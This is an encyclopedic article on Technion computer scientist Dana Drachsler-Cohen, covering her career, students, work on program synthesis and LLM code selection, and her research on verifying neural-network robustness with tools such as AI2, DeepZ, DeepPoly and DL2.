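# Dana Drachsler-Cohen: academic career and research on neural network verification

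## Education, appointments, awards and students

Dana Drachsler-Cohen is a computer scientist at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa. She works on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program or system has a stated property, or for constructing one that does. Since joining the Technion's faculty in 2019, she has applied them mainly to neural networks. Her group, the SAFE lab (Secure Artificial Intelligence via Formal Methods and Engineering), builds programs designed to prove that a network will keep giving the same answer when somebody tampers with its input. Her doctoral research was on program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do, and she turned to neural networks as a postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zurich. She hyphenates her surname in her papers, but Technion web pages usually omit the hyphen.

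### Classifiers, attacks and proofs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training algorithm sets using examples. A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes an image's pixel brightnesses as input, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier assign it the wrong class. The alteration is typically too small for the human eye to notice, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

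A made-up classifier shows how this can happen. It decides whether the top or the bottom of an image is lighter. The image has four grey pixels, two above and two below, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score for "top" is the sum of the two upper pixels. The score for "bottom" should be the sum of the two lower pixels, but training has gone slightly wrong and the lower right pixel counts three times. An image with 0.9 and 0.8 above and 0.3 and 0.2 below scores 1.7 for "top" and 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.9 for "bottom", so the classifier correctly answers "top". If an attacker changes only the lower right pixel, from 0.2 to 0.5, the top is still plainly lighter, but the score for "bottom" rises to 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8 and the classifier answers "bottom". The altered image is called an adversarial example.

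Local robustness is the property that every input in a defined neighbourhood of a given input receives the same class. Whether a classifier has this property depends heavily on the neighbourhood chosen. The usual choice is an L∞ ball, which lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε and so contains all images x′ for which the largest difference |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| is at most ε. With ε = 0.1, the score for "top" in the toy example can fall no lower than 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, and the score for "bottom" can rise no higher than 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3. "Top" still scores higher in the worst case, which proves that the classifier is locally robust for all of the infinitely many images in this neighbourhood. With ε = 0.15, the classifier is not robust, because the score for "top" can fall to 1.4 while the score for "bottom" rises to 1.5.

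Much of Drachsler-Cohen's work concerns a different neighbourhood, the few-pixel or L0 neighbourhood, in which at most t pixels change, each by any amount within the allowed range. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) defines it as the set of images that differ from the original in at most t entries. The toy classifier is not robust in this neighbourhood even at t = 1, because changing one pixel was enough to change its classification, although it withstands a change of 0.1 to all four pixels together.

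A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Random testing is not a sound way to establish robustness. At ε = 0.15 only about one random alteration in five thousand fools the toy classifier, so somebody who tried a thousand would most likely see no failure and might wrongly call the image safe. A sound verifier can still be incomplete. Suppose it saves effort by treating all four pixels as if they counted three times. At ε = 0.1 it then has to allow for a loss of 4 × 3 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is more than the 0.8 by which "top" leads, so it returns "unknown" for an image that is in fact robust.

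Real networks are much harder to analyse than this. They have layers of small computing units, called neurons, between input and output. Most neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier has two cases to consider, and the cases multiply with each such neuron. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe the resulting trade-off. Complete verifiers always reach an answer, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of these neurons. Incomplete verifiers run faster because they replace the exact computation with an overestimate, but their proofs fail more often as the network gets deeper or ε gets larger.

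Local robustness is also a narrow guarantee. It requires only that a classifier give the same answer throughout an image's neighbourhood, so a classifier can be robust around an image it misclassifies, and a proof for one image does not extend to others. In practice, designers check the neighbourhoods of all the images in a test set and use the share that passes to estimate the whole network's robustness. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen accept this as a way of comparing networks, but point out that it guarantees nothing about unseen images. Global robustness would provide that guarantee because it is defined over all possible inputs, but its verifiers cannot yet handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

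### Education and appointments

Drachsler-Cohen became an undergraduate at the Open University at 15, according to a 2021 interview, the Technion's *Reinventing the Electrical Engineer*. She then entered the Technion's Taub Faculty of Computer Science and finished her first degree there in two years through the Rothschild Technion Program for Excellence. An alumni profile, the Technion's *Dana Drachsler Cohen*, dates her time in the programme to 2009–2011. The programme let her register for courses that were already full or whose prerequisites she had not met, according to a 2021 version of the profile, the Technion's *Dana Drachsler Cohen* (2021). This probably helped her finish quickly. In her last summer in the programme, she began research with Erez Petrank on wait-free algorithms for data structures. Such algorithms guarantee that each process sharing a structure finishes its operation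 in a limited number of steps, however slow the other processes are.

She received her doctorate from the same faculty in 2017, supervised by Eran Yahav, on a direct track that skips the separate master's degree. On her web page from those years, Drachsler Cohen listed her subjects as program synthesis and concurrent data structures (which several processes read and change at the same time) and wrote that she wanted to bridge the two. She described synthesis as aiming to make coding accessible to everyone, and concurrent data structures as difficult even for expert programmers. During summer internships at Yahoo! Labs and Microsoft Research, she worked on recommendation systems and data extraction.

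She then spent about two years as a postdoctoral fellow in Martin Vechev's Software Reliability Lab at ETH Zurich, where she co-authored the paper on AI2, an early system for certifying neural networks. In August 2019 she joined the Technion's Faculty of Electrical Engineering, now the Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering.

Technion web pages give different ranks for Drachsler Cohen. She described herself as an associate professor on her own site in August 2026. The Technion's faculty list still listed her as an assistant professor in July 2026, as did the alumni profile in June. Her own site is the most likely to be up to date, though it doesn't give a date for the promotion.

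### Awards and grants

The 2021 Technion interview names all five of her awards, which date from her doctorate to her first years on the faculty. As a doctoral student she held the Zeff and Jacobs fellowships and won the Muriel and David Jacknow Prize for Excellence in Teaching. The prize recognized her teaching in the spring semester of 2014 and the winter semester of 2015, and the computer science faculty announced it on 7 June 2016 in the Technion's *CS Student Wins the Muriel and David Jacknow Prize* (2016). At ETH Zurich she won an ETH postdoctoral fellowship.

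The fifth is the Alon Scholarship, which Israel's Council for Higher Education gives to outstanding young scientists. She received it the year before the interview. The Technion's *Hot topics in the lives of young researchers* (2022), a notice of a talk she gave to students, lists it as the Alon Fellowship for young faculty members. According to the notice, she completed her computer science studies summa cum laude and graduated from Lapidim, another Technion programme for students.

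Her papers acknowledge two research grants from the Israel Science Foundation but do not give the amounts. Grant 2605/20 supported *Verification of Neural Networks Local Differential Classification Privacy* (2023), whose co-authors include her students Roie Reshef and Anan Kabaha, and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), which she wrote with Kabaha. Grant 2607/25 supported her work with Tzour-Shaday on verifying images in batches. The endings of the grant numbers presumably mark the years 2020 and 2025.

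### Students

On 14 November 2025, the SAFE lab's group page at the Technion listed five current students and four alumni. The thesis titles and years below come from the Technion's register, *PhD and MSc Theses*, which has entries for only two of these people.

| Student | Degree | Status in November 2025 | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Yuviler | PhD | current | |
| Yuval Shapira | MSc | current | |
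| Neta Katz | MSc | current | |
| Saar Tzour-Shaday | MSc | current | |
| Roni Ash | MSc | current | |
| Anan Kabaha | PhD | alumnus | |
| Julian Mour | MSc | alumnus | |
| Roie Reshef | MSc | alumnus | *Verification of Neural Networks' Privacy* (2023) |
| Itai Mesery | MSc | alumnus | *Imperceptible Multi-Patch Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Programs* (2022) |

Mesery's thesis studies robustness through attacks that alter only several small patches of an image. Reshef's thesis is on the same subject as the 2023 privacy paper. Among the other students, Shapira has co-authored work with Drachsler-Cohen on few-pixel perturbations, Tzour-Shaday on batch verification, and Kabaha on global robustness.

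### Public statements

Drachsler-Cohen told the Technion in 2021 that a crash in Zoom is annoying, but that in other systems "bugs can lead to fatal malfunctions". Her examples were medical devices, autonomous cars and the cooling systems for coronavirus vaccines. She added that industries will not adopt such systems unless they are very reliable. In her research statement for the Technion's 2021 profile, she likewise said that formal methods are meant to make new technologies more reliable and so "expedite their adoption in real-world applications".

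In 2021 Drachsler-Cohen named deep learning, computer networks and blockchain frameworks as the areas she wanted to make safe. By August 2026 her stated aims for the SAFE lab concerned only deep learning. In them she writes that attacks on these models succeed by "exploiting what we do not know about the deep models' decision process". The lab aims to prove safety properties mathematically, with an emphasis on practical systems that scale further than existing methods. She also wants its algorithms to make models more transparent, using programs and properties tailored to the models. The sources consulted contain no statement by her on wider questions of AI risk or policy, except that the introduction to her paper with Tzour-Shaday briefly mentions European AI regulation as another reason to guarantee the safety of image classifiers.

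She has spoken at more length about women in engineering. At the time of the 2021 Technion interview, her faculty's website listed almost sixty active members, of whom five, or roughly one in twelve, were women. According to the interview, the share in the non-technical faculties of Israeli universities was 32 percent in 2016. Drachsler-Cohen, who was the only woman in the lab for most of her time in Zurich, thinks the gap may come from prejudice, and she would like schools to introduce pupils to electrical engineering and other sciences early. In support, she cites a large 2018 study which found that girls get higher grades than boys on average from primary school through university, including in mathematics and science. This is evidence against ability as the explanation, but it does not by itself show that prejudice is the cause.

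Over the years, Drachsler-Cohen had also met many female students and professionals who doubted their abilities, and she set up a faculty programme to encourage them. Participants meet successful women in the field, discuss problems they have run into, and get advice and professional tools. She said it sometimes takes somebody from outside to dispel self-doubt, and she invited students who had nobody like that around them to contact her.

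In December 2022, she spoke to the Lapidim students about choosing a career in research. According to the Technion's notice, she discussed questions such as whether to work in industry first, how to pick a topic and a supervisor, and whether one can change one's mind later.

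## Doctoral research and later work on program synthesis

Drachsler-Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Exact Programming by Example* (2017), deals with a weakness in programming by example, a popular kind of program synthesis. A user supplies a few inputs with the outputs they should produce, and a synthesizer (the software that constructs the program) looks for a program that fits them. People who cannot code can use this method, but many programs fit the same few examples, so the one the synthesizer finds may be wrong on every other input. The Technion's announcement of her thesis seminar, *Exact Programming by Examples* (2017), calls this an inherent problem of the approach.

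In *Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav (2017) describe a law firm's crisis manager who types messages to colleagues in Excel, each beginning with "Hi" and a name. By the third message, Flash Fill, Excel's built-in synthesizer, has found a program and completes the rest of the list. The program forms the greeting from an "H" and the second letter of the colleague's first name, which produces "Hi" for Diane but would produce "Ha" for Mary.

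### Abstract examples

Users could check the program by reading it, but programming by example is meant to spare them that. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues instead show users patterns called abstract examples. Each pattern stands for many input-output pairs, possibly infinitely many, and describes what a candidate program does on part of its inputs. Formally, an abstract example is a set of input-output pairs in which no input has two different outputs. It is an abstract example for a program P if P produces every pair in the set.

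Suppose a user wants the first letter of each word and offers one example, noon → n. The synthesizer might produce a program that returns the last letter, since that also turns "noon" into "n". It then derives the abstract example Xa → a from this program, which means that any sequence of characters X followed by one character a becomes a. The user rejects this and gives a counterexample, cat → c. The next program returns the first letter, and its abstract example is aX → a. The user accepts. Only the empty word is left, and the synthesizer stops once the user confirms that it should stay empty.

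The candidate must now be correct on all inputs, because the accepted abstract examples together cover every input. On each input, the candidate gives the output in the example that covers it, because the synthesizer derives abstract examples only from the candidate's behavior. The user's intended program gives the same output, because the user accepted the example. The argument holds only if the user never accepts a wrong pattern, and it does not limit how many candidates the user may have to reject first. Accepted patterns remain useful even if the user later rejects the candidate they came from, because the synthesizer can discard every other program that contradicts them.

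An algorithm called L-SEP finds the patterns by starting from an ordinary input and replacing one character at a time with something more general, such as a symbol for any single character or any sequence. After each replacement, it looks for an output pattern that still matches the candidate on all the inputs now covered, and undoes the replacement if it finds none. The patterns suit text editing but not much else. They cannot describe palindromes, because they cannot relate the characters of an input to each other. For a program that multiplies two digits, most of the patterns are no more general than ordinary examples such as 9 2 → 18.

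The main experiments used programs that manipulate strings of eight bits, and a logic solver simulated the user. The baseline method presents the whole program and asks for a counterexample if it is wrong. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues assembled three sets of 50 programs, for which the baseline had needed at least four, six and eight examples, respectively. In the hardest set, abstract examples cut the average number of ordinary examples from 10.26 to 6.62, with a reduction for 96 percent of the programs. In the easiest set, the average fell from 5.64 to 4.42, with a reduction for 68 percent.

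The programs were chosen by how badly the baseline did on them, which probably widens the gap. But the solver could check a whole program without error, which few human users could do, and this favours the baseline. The saving also has a drawback, because in the hardest set the user saw about three abstract examples for each rejected program, and fully describing the final program took 13 on average. String programs needed fewer, with one or two abstract examples describing four of the five that the researchers tried. No people took part, so how well users would judge such patterns is still an open question.

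Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues treat their method as a form of exact learning, in which a learner identifies a target by questioning a teacher. The learner can ask a membership question, about a single input, or an equivalence question, about whether a whole hypothesis is right and, if not, where it fails. In *Learning Disjunctions of Predicates*, Bshouty, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2017) studied what a learner can identify with membership questions alone. The target is a rule that joins conditions from a known list with "or". Their algorithm, SPEX, always finds the exact rule. If the list has n conditions, SPEX asks at most n times as many questions as the best possible algorithm needs in its worst case. The same method works for rules that use "and". Bshouty and colleagues built it into a synthesizer for people such as financial analysts, who teach it a pattern in a price chart by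 answering questions about sample charts.

### Search trees for many processors

Her other doctoral subject was the binary search tree, a structure that stores keys, such as numbers, so that a computer can find them quickly. Each key is stored at a node, with smaller keys below it on the left and larger ones below it on the right. Searches can go wrong when several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use one tree. Drachsler, Vechev and Yahav (2014) give an example in *Practical Concurrent Binary Search Trees via Logical Ordering*, using the keys 1, 3, 7 and 9. The 3 is at the top, with 1 on its left and 9 on its right, and 7 is below 9 on the left. One thread searches for 7, reaches 9 and pauses. Another thread then deletes 3 and moves 7 into its place. The first thread resumes at 9, finds nothing on the left and reports that 7 is missing, although it was in the tree all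 along.

They solve this by storing the order of the keys separately from the shape of the tree. Each node also records the keys just before and after its own, and moving nodes around does not change this order. If a thread searching for 7 reaches a dead end at 9, it looks up the key before 9. If that key is 7, the search has succeeded; if it is 3, then 7 is absent. Searches therefore need no locks, which make other threads wait, and can continue while other threads rearrange the tree. However, each node takes more memory and each change takes more work.

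Drachsler and colleagues compared the speed of their balanced tree with that of five existing structures on a 64-core machine, using up to 256 threads. When the threads only searched, the balanced tree was faster than the best existing search trees. When half the operations were insertions and deletions, it was somewhat slower than its rivals while the tree was small, but matched them as the tree grew. Four researchers pointed out in parallel that two steps of the published search procedure were in the wrong order, and a correction swaps them. Researchers later proved the balanced tree correct using a technique they presented at SPLASH (2020), a programming conference. Earlier methods of simplifying such proofs could not handle it.

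Vechev, her later postdoctoral host, was a co-author five years before she joined the Technion's faculty, and again on the SPEX paper. Drachsler-Cohen, Vechev and Yahav (2018) returned to search trees in *Practical concurrent traversals in search trees*. Many concurrent algorithms let a thread search freely and then check whether other threads interfered. The check must be strict enough to prevent wrong answers without making threads restart unnecessarily. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for this check and used it to design a lock-free search for any search tree. They report that their algorithms outperformed existing ones.

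### Synthesis with Tom Yuviler

At the Technion, Drachsler-Cohen returned to synthesis with her doctoral student Tom Yuviler, initially applying it to classifiers. Their first joint paper in her Technion publication list, *Publications*, is *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023), which applies synthesis to attacks that change a single pixel, the smallest case of the few-pixel neighbourhood. In this field, a sketch is a program with gaps for the synthesizer to fill.

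*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (2025) moves from attack to defence, using synthesized programs meant to make a network harder to fool. Most of her other recent papers are about verifying networks, not repairing them. Both papers with Yuviler use synthesis, as the thesis did, but they are about how a classifier behaves, whereas the thesis was about what a computer user wants.

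*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) is closer to the thesis. A large language model (LLM) that writes a program from a description often gets it wrong, but if it makes 25 attempts, one of them may well be right. Existing methods for selecting the right one run the attempts on test inputs, and they can fail because the inputs do not separate right programs from wrong ones, much as in programming by example. *ExPairT-LLM* treats selection as exact learning, the framework of the 2017 papers, although it cites neither of them, but the teacher is now a language model that makes mistakes.

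Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ask the language model for comparisons because the usual questions do not suit it as a teacher. Asking whether one output is right may take very many attempts before the answer is yes, and language models are not good enough at judging whether a whole program is correct. In a pairwise membership question, the model compares two sets of outputs for the same inputs and picks the better one. In a pairwise equivalence question, it must find an input on which two programs differ, if one exists.

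In their example, the task is to return the length of a word. The algorithm runs four candidate programs on "Banana" and groups them by output. Two return 6, one returns 5 and one returns 4. In a tournament, the model then compares each pair of outputs, and the winner of each comparison scores a point. The group with output 6 wins. It contains a correct program and one that returns 6 for every word, so the algorithm queries the model about whether the two are equivalent. The model returns "Apple" as an input that separates them. The algorithm runs both programs on "Apple" to confirm this, gets 5 and 6, and holds another comparison, which the correct program wins. The process ends when the model can no longer separate the programs in the winning group.

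The algorithm provably returns a correct program if the model's answers are all correct, at least one candidate is correct, and every candidate stops and always gives the same output for the same input. With n candidates, the algorithm needs at most n(n − 1)/2 questions of each kind, or 300 for 25 candidates.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen give probabilities that the right group wins when the model can make mistakes. They assume that answers are independent, that the model chooses the right group over a wrong one with a probability p above one half, and that it picks at random between two wrong groups. In simulations with p of at least 0.9 and 25 or more wrong groups, the right group won at least 89 percent of the time. In a test with OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge, they estimated p at 0.87 for programs by one model and 0.96 for programs by another. They argue that answers are independent because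 each question is a separate call to a model with no memory of the others. Independence is the weakest of the assumptions, because a model that misreads the task once may misread it the same way every time.

A separate risk is that the algorithm fails to notice a wrong program in the winning group. In the same test, the model found a separating input for 61 to 72 percent of the pairs in which one program was right and the other wrong. At 61 percent, an algorithm that compares a correct program with five wrong ones has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.39⁵) of detecting at least one of them, but only a 61 percent chance if there is a single wrong program.

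The main experiments used three standard collections of programming tasks (HumanEval, MBPP and APPS), with 25 candidate programs per task and o1-mini as the judge. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen compared their method with B4, the best earlier method, which uses statistics to estimate which programs and tests to trust, and with CodeT, which favours programs that agree with generated tests and with each other. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each method returned a correct program. The HumanEval and MBPP figures are averages over five program-writing models, while the APPS figures come from one model.

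| Tasks | ExPairT-LLM | B4 | CodeT | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.6 | 72.5 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| MBPP | 81.8 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 50.0 |
| APPS | 81.4 | 54.3 | 50.2 | 25.8 |

ExPairT-LLM beat B4 by an average of 13.0 percentage points and CodeT by 16.6 across all eleven combinations of tasks and models. The two best methods tied in one combination, at 84.4 percent. The percentages leave out tasks for which all candidate programs were right or all were wrong, so they measure how well each method chooses among candidates, not success rates over whole collections. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because ExPairT-LLM could query o1-mini, a reasoning model, while the other methods used test examples generated for earlier research.

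In a further experiment, each model wrote ten candidates and judged them itself, without help from a stronger model. On LiveCodeBench, another collection, selection raised o1-mini's score from 66.7 to 95.8 percent, DeepSeek-R1's from 55.7 to 88.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71.4 to 92.9. The smallest gain was DeepSeek-R1's on APPS, from 56.3 to 64.3. The experiment compared these results only with the first program each model wrote, so it shows that selection helps but not how ExPairT-LLM ranks against other selection methods. Newer models have since overtaken all three models tested.

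The tournament contributes most of the benefit. On HumanEval, choosing the largest group instead lowered the score by 24.6 points, while leaving out the equivalence questions lowered it by 7.7. The method used an average of 25.7 questions per task, far below the worst case. It works only for programs that take an input and return an output, which excludes programs such as one that only updates a database.

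## Neural network certification at ETH Zurich

During her postdoctoral fellowship at ETH Zurich, Drachsler-Cohen worked with Martin Vechev's group on proving properties of neural networks. She developed the verifier AI2 (Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence) with Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Petar Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Vechev, and they presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018. AI2 was the first sound verifier that could handle convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier that slides small filters across the picture.

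### How AI2 works

*AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, begins with an image of a handwritten 8. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is white, an attacker may raise any pixel above 0.915 to any higher value up to 1. The image has 84 such pixels. If each pixel's brightness is stored as a 64-bit number, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible altered images, too many to run through the classifier one by one.

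AI2 uses abstract interpretation, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs. The technique tracks a simple shape containing all possible values through a program, instead of tracking each value individually. An image with 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, so a set of altered images is a region of that space. AI2 first encloses this region in a shape.

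AI2 then computes what each layer of the network does to the shape. A layer first multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up, which stretches and tilts the shape. The layer then applies ReLU. For each neuron, AI2 cuts the shape where the neuron's value is zero, flattens the negative part to zero, and encloses both parts in a new shape. After the last layer, every point in the shape is a list of class scores. If "8" has the highest score at every point, the classifier gives all 10¹¹⁵⁴ images the right class.

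The enclosing steps may add points that no real image produces, but they never leave out a point that one does. AI2 is therefore sound. How many extra points creep in depends on the kind of shape, and the researchers compared three:

- A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each value separately.
- A zonotope is a symmetric shape with flat sides. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of "noise terms" between −1 and 1. Two values can share a noise term, which records that they rise and fall together.
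- A polyhedron can have any flat sides, so any list of linear inequalities can describe it.

In their small example, the input (x₁, x₂) can be (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) or (2, 2). The first output, before ReLU, is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, and the property to prove is y₁ ≥ −2. For these inputs, y₁ is −1, 1, −1 and 2, so the property holds by a margin of at least 1.

The tightest box around the inputs is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. The proof fails because y₁ = −3 at the box's corner (0, 3). No input lies at that corner, but the box does not capture the fact that x₁ is 0 only when x₂ is 1. The zonotope in the paper describes the inputs as x₁ = 1 + 0.5a + 0.5b and x₂ = 2 + 0.5a + 0.5c, with a, b and c between −1 and 1. This gives y₁ = 0.5a + b − 0.5c, which cannot fall below −2, so the proof just succeeds. One side of the polyhedron is the inequality x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, which gives y₁ ≥ −1, the true minimum.

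AI2 cannot prove this true property with the box, so it is incomplete, and when a proof fails, the user cannot tell whether the property is false. Zonotopes have the same weakness. ReLU outputs are never negative, yet in the same example the zonotope for y₁ includes values down to −1, so AI2 could not prove even that y₁ ≥ 0.

### What the experiments found

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on 20 networks, the largest with 53,000 neurons. They trained the networks on two standard collections, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For the main tests they took ten images from each collection and six values of δ, the limit on brightening, which gave 60 properties per network. The attacker may brighten only pixels with a value of 1 − δ or above. The values of δ ranged from 0.001 to 0.085, the value used in the example of the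 8.

The table compares the shapes on the small example and on the largest fully connected networks, which had nine layers of 200 neurons. In a fully connected network, each neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

| Shape | Lowest y₁ in the example (true value −1) | MNIST properties proved, of 60 | CIFAR-10 properties proved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −3 | 11 | 25 |
| Zonotope | −2 | 43 | 35 |
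| Polyhedron | −1 | too slow | too slow |

Polyhedra lose the least information, but took several days even on the smallest networks. Zonotopes were the practical compromise, averaging under ten seconds per property on the fully connected MNIST networks. AI2 can also keep several zonotopes instead of merging everything into one after each cut, which proves more properties but takes longer.

On the convolutional MNIST network, AI2 proved 80 percent of the properties with zonotopes at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045, where it proved none with boxes. These percentages are rough because they come from ten images, so 80 percent means eight images. On the CIFAR-10 network, the results for the two shapes were closer, and at the two largest limits AI2 proved the same properties with both. It finished within a minute and a half on the MNIST network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

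The researchers also ran Reluplex, the leading verifier at the time, which is sound and complete but did not support convolutional networks. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two systems proved roughly the same properties. With 1,200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of 60 using up to 64 zonotopes, while Reluplex proved 3 within its limit of one hour per property. With 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. When the researchers removed the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than a day for a property that AI2 had already proved. However, Reluplex disproved some properties of the largest network by finding adversarial examples, which AI2 cannot do.

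Gehr and colleagues then used AI2 to compare three defences, which are training methods meant to make a network harder to fool. They considered the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves an image in a direction likely to turn it into an adversarial example. For 20 random MNIST images, they searched for the largest step δ up to which AI2 could prove that the network's classification would stay the same.

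| Training | Average proved step |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.026 |
| GSS (penalizes errors under the attack) | 0.031 |
| Ensemble (also uses attacks on other networks) | 0.042 |
| MMSTV (trains on a stronger attack with many steps) | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the longest proved step for all 20 images. The proofs cover only a straight line from each image, so an attacker who moves in another direction might still succeed. The proved steps are also lower limits, so part of MMSTV's lead could come from its network being easier to analyse rather than harder to fool.

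### DeepZ and DeepPoly

Others in Vechev's group, ETH's SRI Lab, soon improved on AI2. The lab's list of papers, *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, shows Drachsler-Cohen as an author of AI2 but not of its successors, DeepZ and DeepPoly. Gehr and Vechev worked on all three.

DeepZ also uses zonotopes. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, identify AI2's handling of ReLU as its main limitation, because cutting a zonotope and enclosing the parts again is slow and adds many extra points. DeepZ replaces this with a single formula. If a neuron's input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, DeepZ encloses the output y between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l):

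λx ≤ y ≤ λ(x − l)

For an input x between −1 and 1, DeepZ bounds the output y by 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, using the slope that minimizes the area between the two lines. On a network with 610 neurons, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and proved more properties. On a network with 88,500 neurons, it proved 97 percent of the properties when every pixel could change by 0.1, taking an average of 133 seconds each. The researchers had trained the larger network with DiffAI, a defence that uses abstract interpretation, so ordinary networks of that size may be much harder to certify.

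*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which recovers some of the precision of polyhedra while keeping computation manageable. Full polyhedra can need exponentially many inequalities, so DeepPoly allows each neuron only a numerical range and one lower and one upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons. For the same input between −1 and 1, DeepPoly keeps DeepZ's upper line but uses y ≥ 0 as the lower bound, which rules out impossible negative outputs.

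On an MNIST network with 1,810 neurons, and with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, DeepPoly proved 69 percent of the properties and DeepZ 46 percent. On a network with 88,500 neurons, both proved 97 percent, but DeepPoly took three times as long. DeepPoly could also prove robustness when an attacker rotates the image, by dividing the range of angles into small parts and checking each. Both successors allow for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

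### Training with logic: DL2

Drachsler-Cohen's other neural network project in Zurich was DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic), presented at the machine learning conference ICML (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019). Unlike AI2, which analyses a finished network, DL2 can influence what a network learns. A user writes a logical constraint, and DL2 translates it into a loss, a number that training is designed to minimise.

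The translation turns the constraint "s is at most t" into max(s − t, 0), which is zero if the constraint holds and otherwise equals the amount by which s exceeds t. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. The total loss is therefore zero exactly when the whole constraint holds.

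Suppose a constraint requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, and both values are currently 0.2. The loss is |0.2 − 1| + |0.2 − 1| = 1.6, and an optimizer can reduce it by increasing either value. An earlier method, Probabilistic Soft Logic, translates the same constraint into max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). This expression is zero at the current values, although the constraint is false, and it stays zero under small changes, so it gives the optimizer no direction to move in.

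Some constraints apply to a whole neighbourhood of an image. For these, training alternates between searching the neighbourhood for an input that violates the constraint and adjusting the network to reduce the loss at that input.

Fischer and colleagues tried several kinds of training:

- On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they labelled only a fifth of the training images. The constraint was that the total probability of each group of related classes, such as baby, boy and woman, should be close to either 0 or 1. The share of test cases satisfying it rose from 74.8 to 90.9 percent, and accuracy rose from 45.2 to 47.4 percent.
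- A network learned to estimate shortest distances in graphs of 15 points from logical rules alone, without any correct answers. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on the answers.
- On CIFAR-10 they required the correct class to keep a high probability throughout an image's neighbourhood. The share satisfying this rose from 0 to 99.95 percent, with accuracy unchanged at 92.2 percent.

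Other constraints had larger drawbacks. One, which limited how fast a network's scores could change between nearby inputs, cut accuracy on clothing images from 92.8 to 81.1 percent. Constraints on neighbourhoods also made training about ten times slower.

DL2 computes the loss only at the inputs its search finds, so even the 99.95 percent figure is not the share of cases in which the constraint was proved to hold throughout the neighbourhood. The search follows the slope of the loss and can get stuck before it reaches a violation. A loss of zero proves that the constraint holds at the inputs checked, but a verifier such as AI2 would still be needed to rule out violations elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

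DL2 also lets users search a trained network for inputs with chosen properties, such as an image that two networks classify differently. In tests on five image collections, it usually found an answer within 40 seconds. When it found none within two minutes, the researchers did not know whether one existed.

### Smart contracts, privacy and computer networks

In a talk at the Technion on 29 January 2019, Drachsler-Cohen presented AI2 and DL2 alongside work on blockchains and computer networks. The abstract (Technion, 2019) describes their common goal as making new kinds of software safe and reliable through automated verification and synthesis.

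The blockchain work concerns smart contracts, programs that can control large sums of money and that nobody can correct once they are on the blockchain. *SECURIFY* (Tsankov, Gervais and colleagues, 2018) checks a contract's code for patterns that prove it safe or unsafe in some respect, and issues a warning if neither kind matches. One unsafe pattern catches flaws like the one that let any user declare himself the owner of certain digital wallets, which a thief used to take $30 million in July 2017. *VerX* (Permenev, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2019) proves requirements specific to one contract, such as that investors can claim refunds only if deposits never reached a set target. It verified 77 of 83 requirements from 12 real projects without further help from the user. It assumes that calls from outside contracts cannot produce new behaviour, which the researchers say is true of most real contracts.

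*DP-Finder* (Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) looks for failures of differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data barely affects the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. It searches for two nearly identical inputs whose outputs differ enough to reveal a large privacy loss, which can expose a mistaken claim about how private an algorithm is. Drachsler-Cohen also worked on computer networks with Rüdiger Birkner, Laurent Vanbever and Vechev. Net2Text answers operators' questions in plain English about where traffic flows, and Config2Spec works out from a network's configuration which policies the network enforces. Vechev co-authored all seven projects, Tsankov four (AI2, Securify, VerX and DP-Finder) and Gehr three (AI2, DL2 and DP-Finder).

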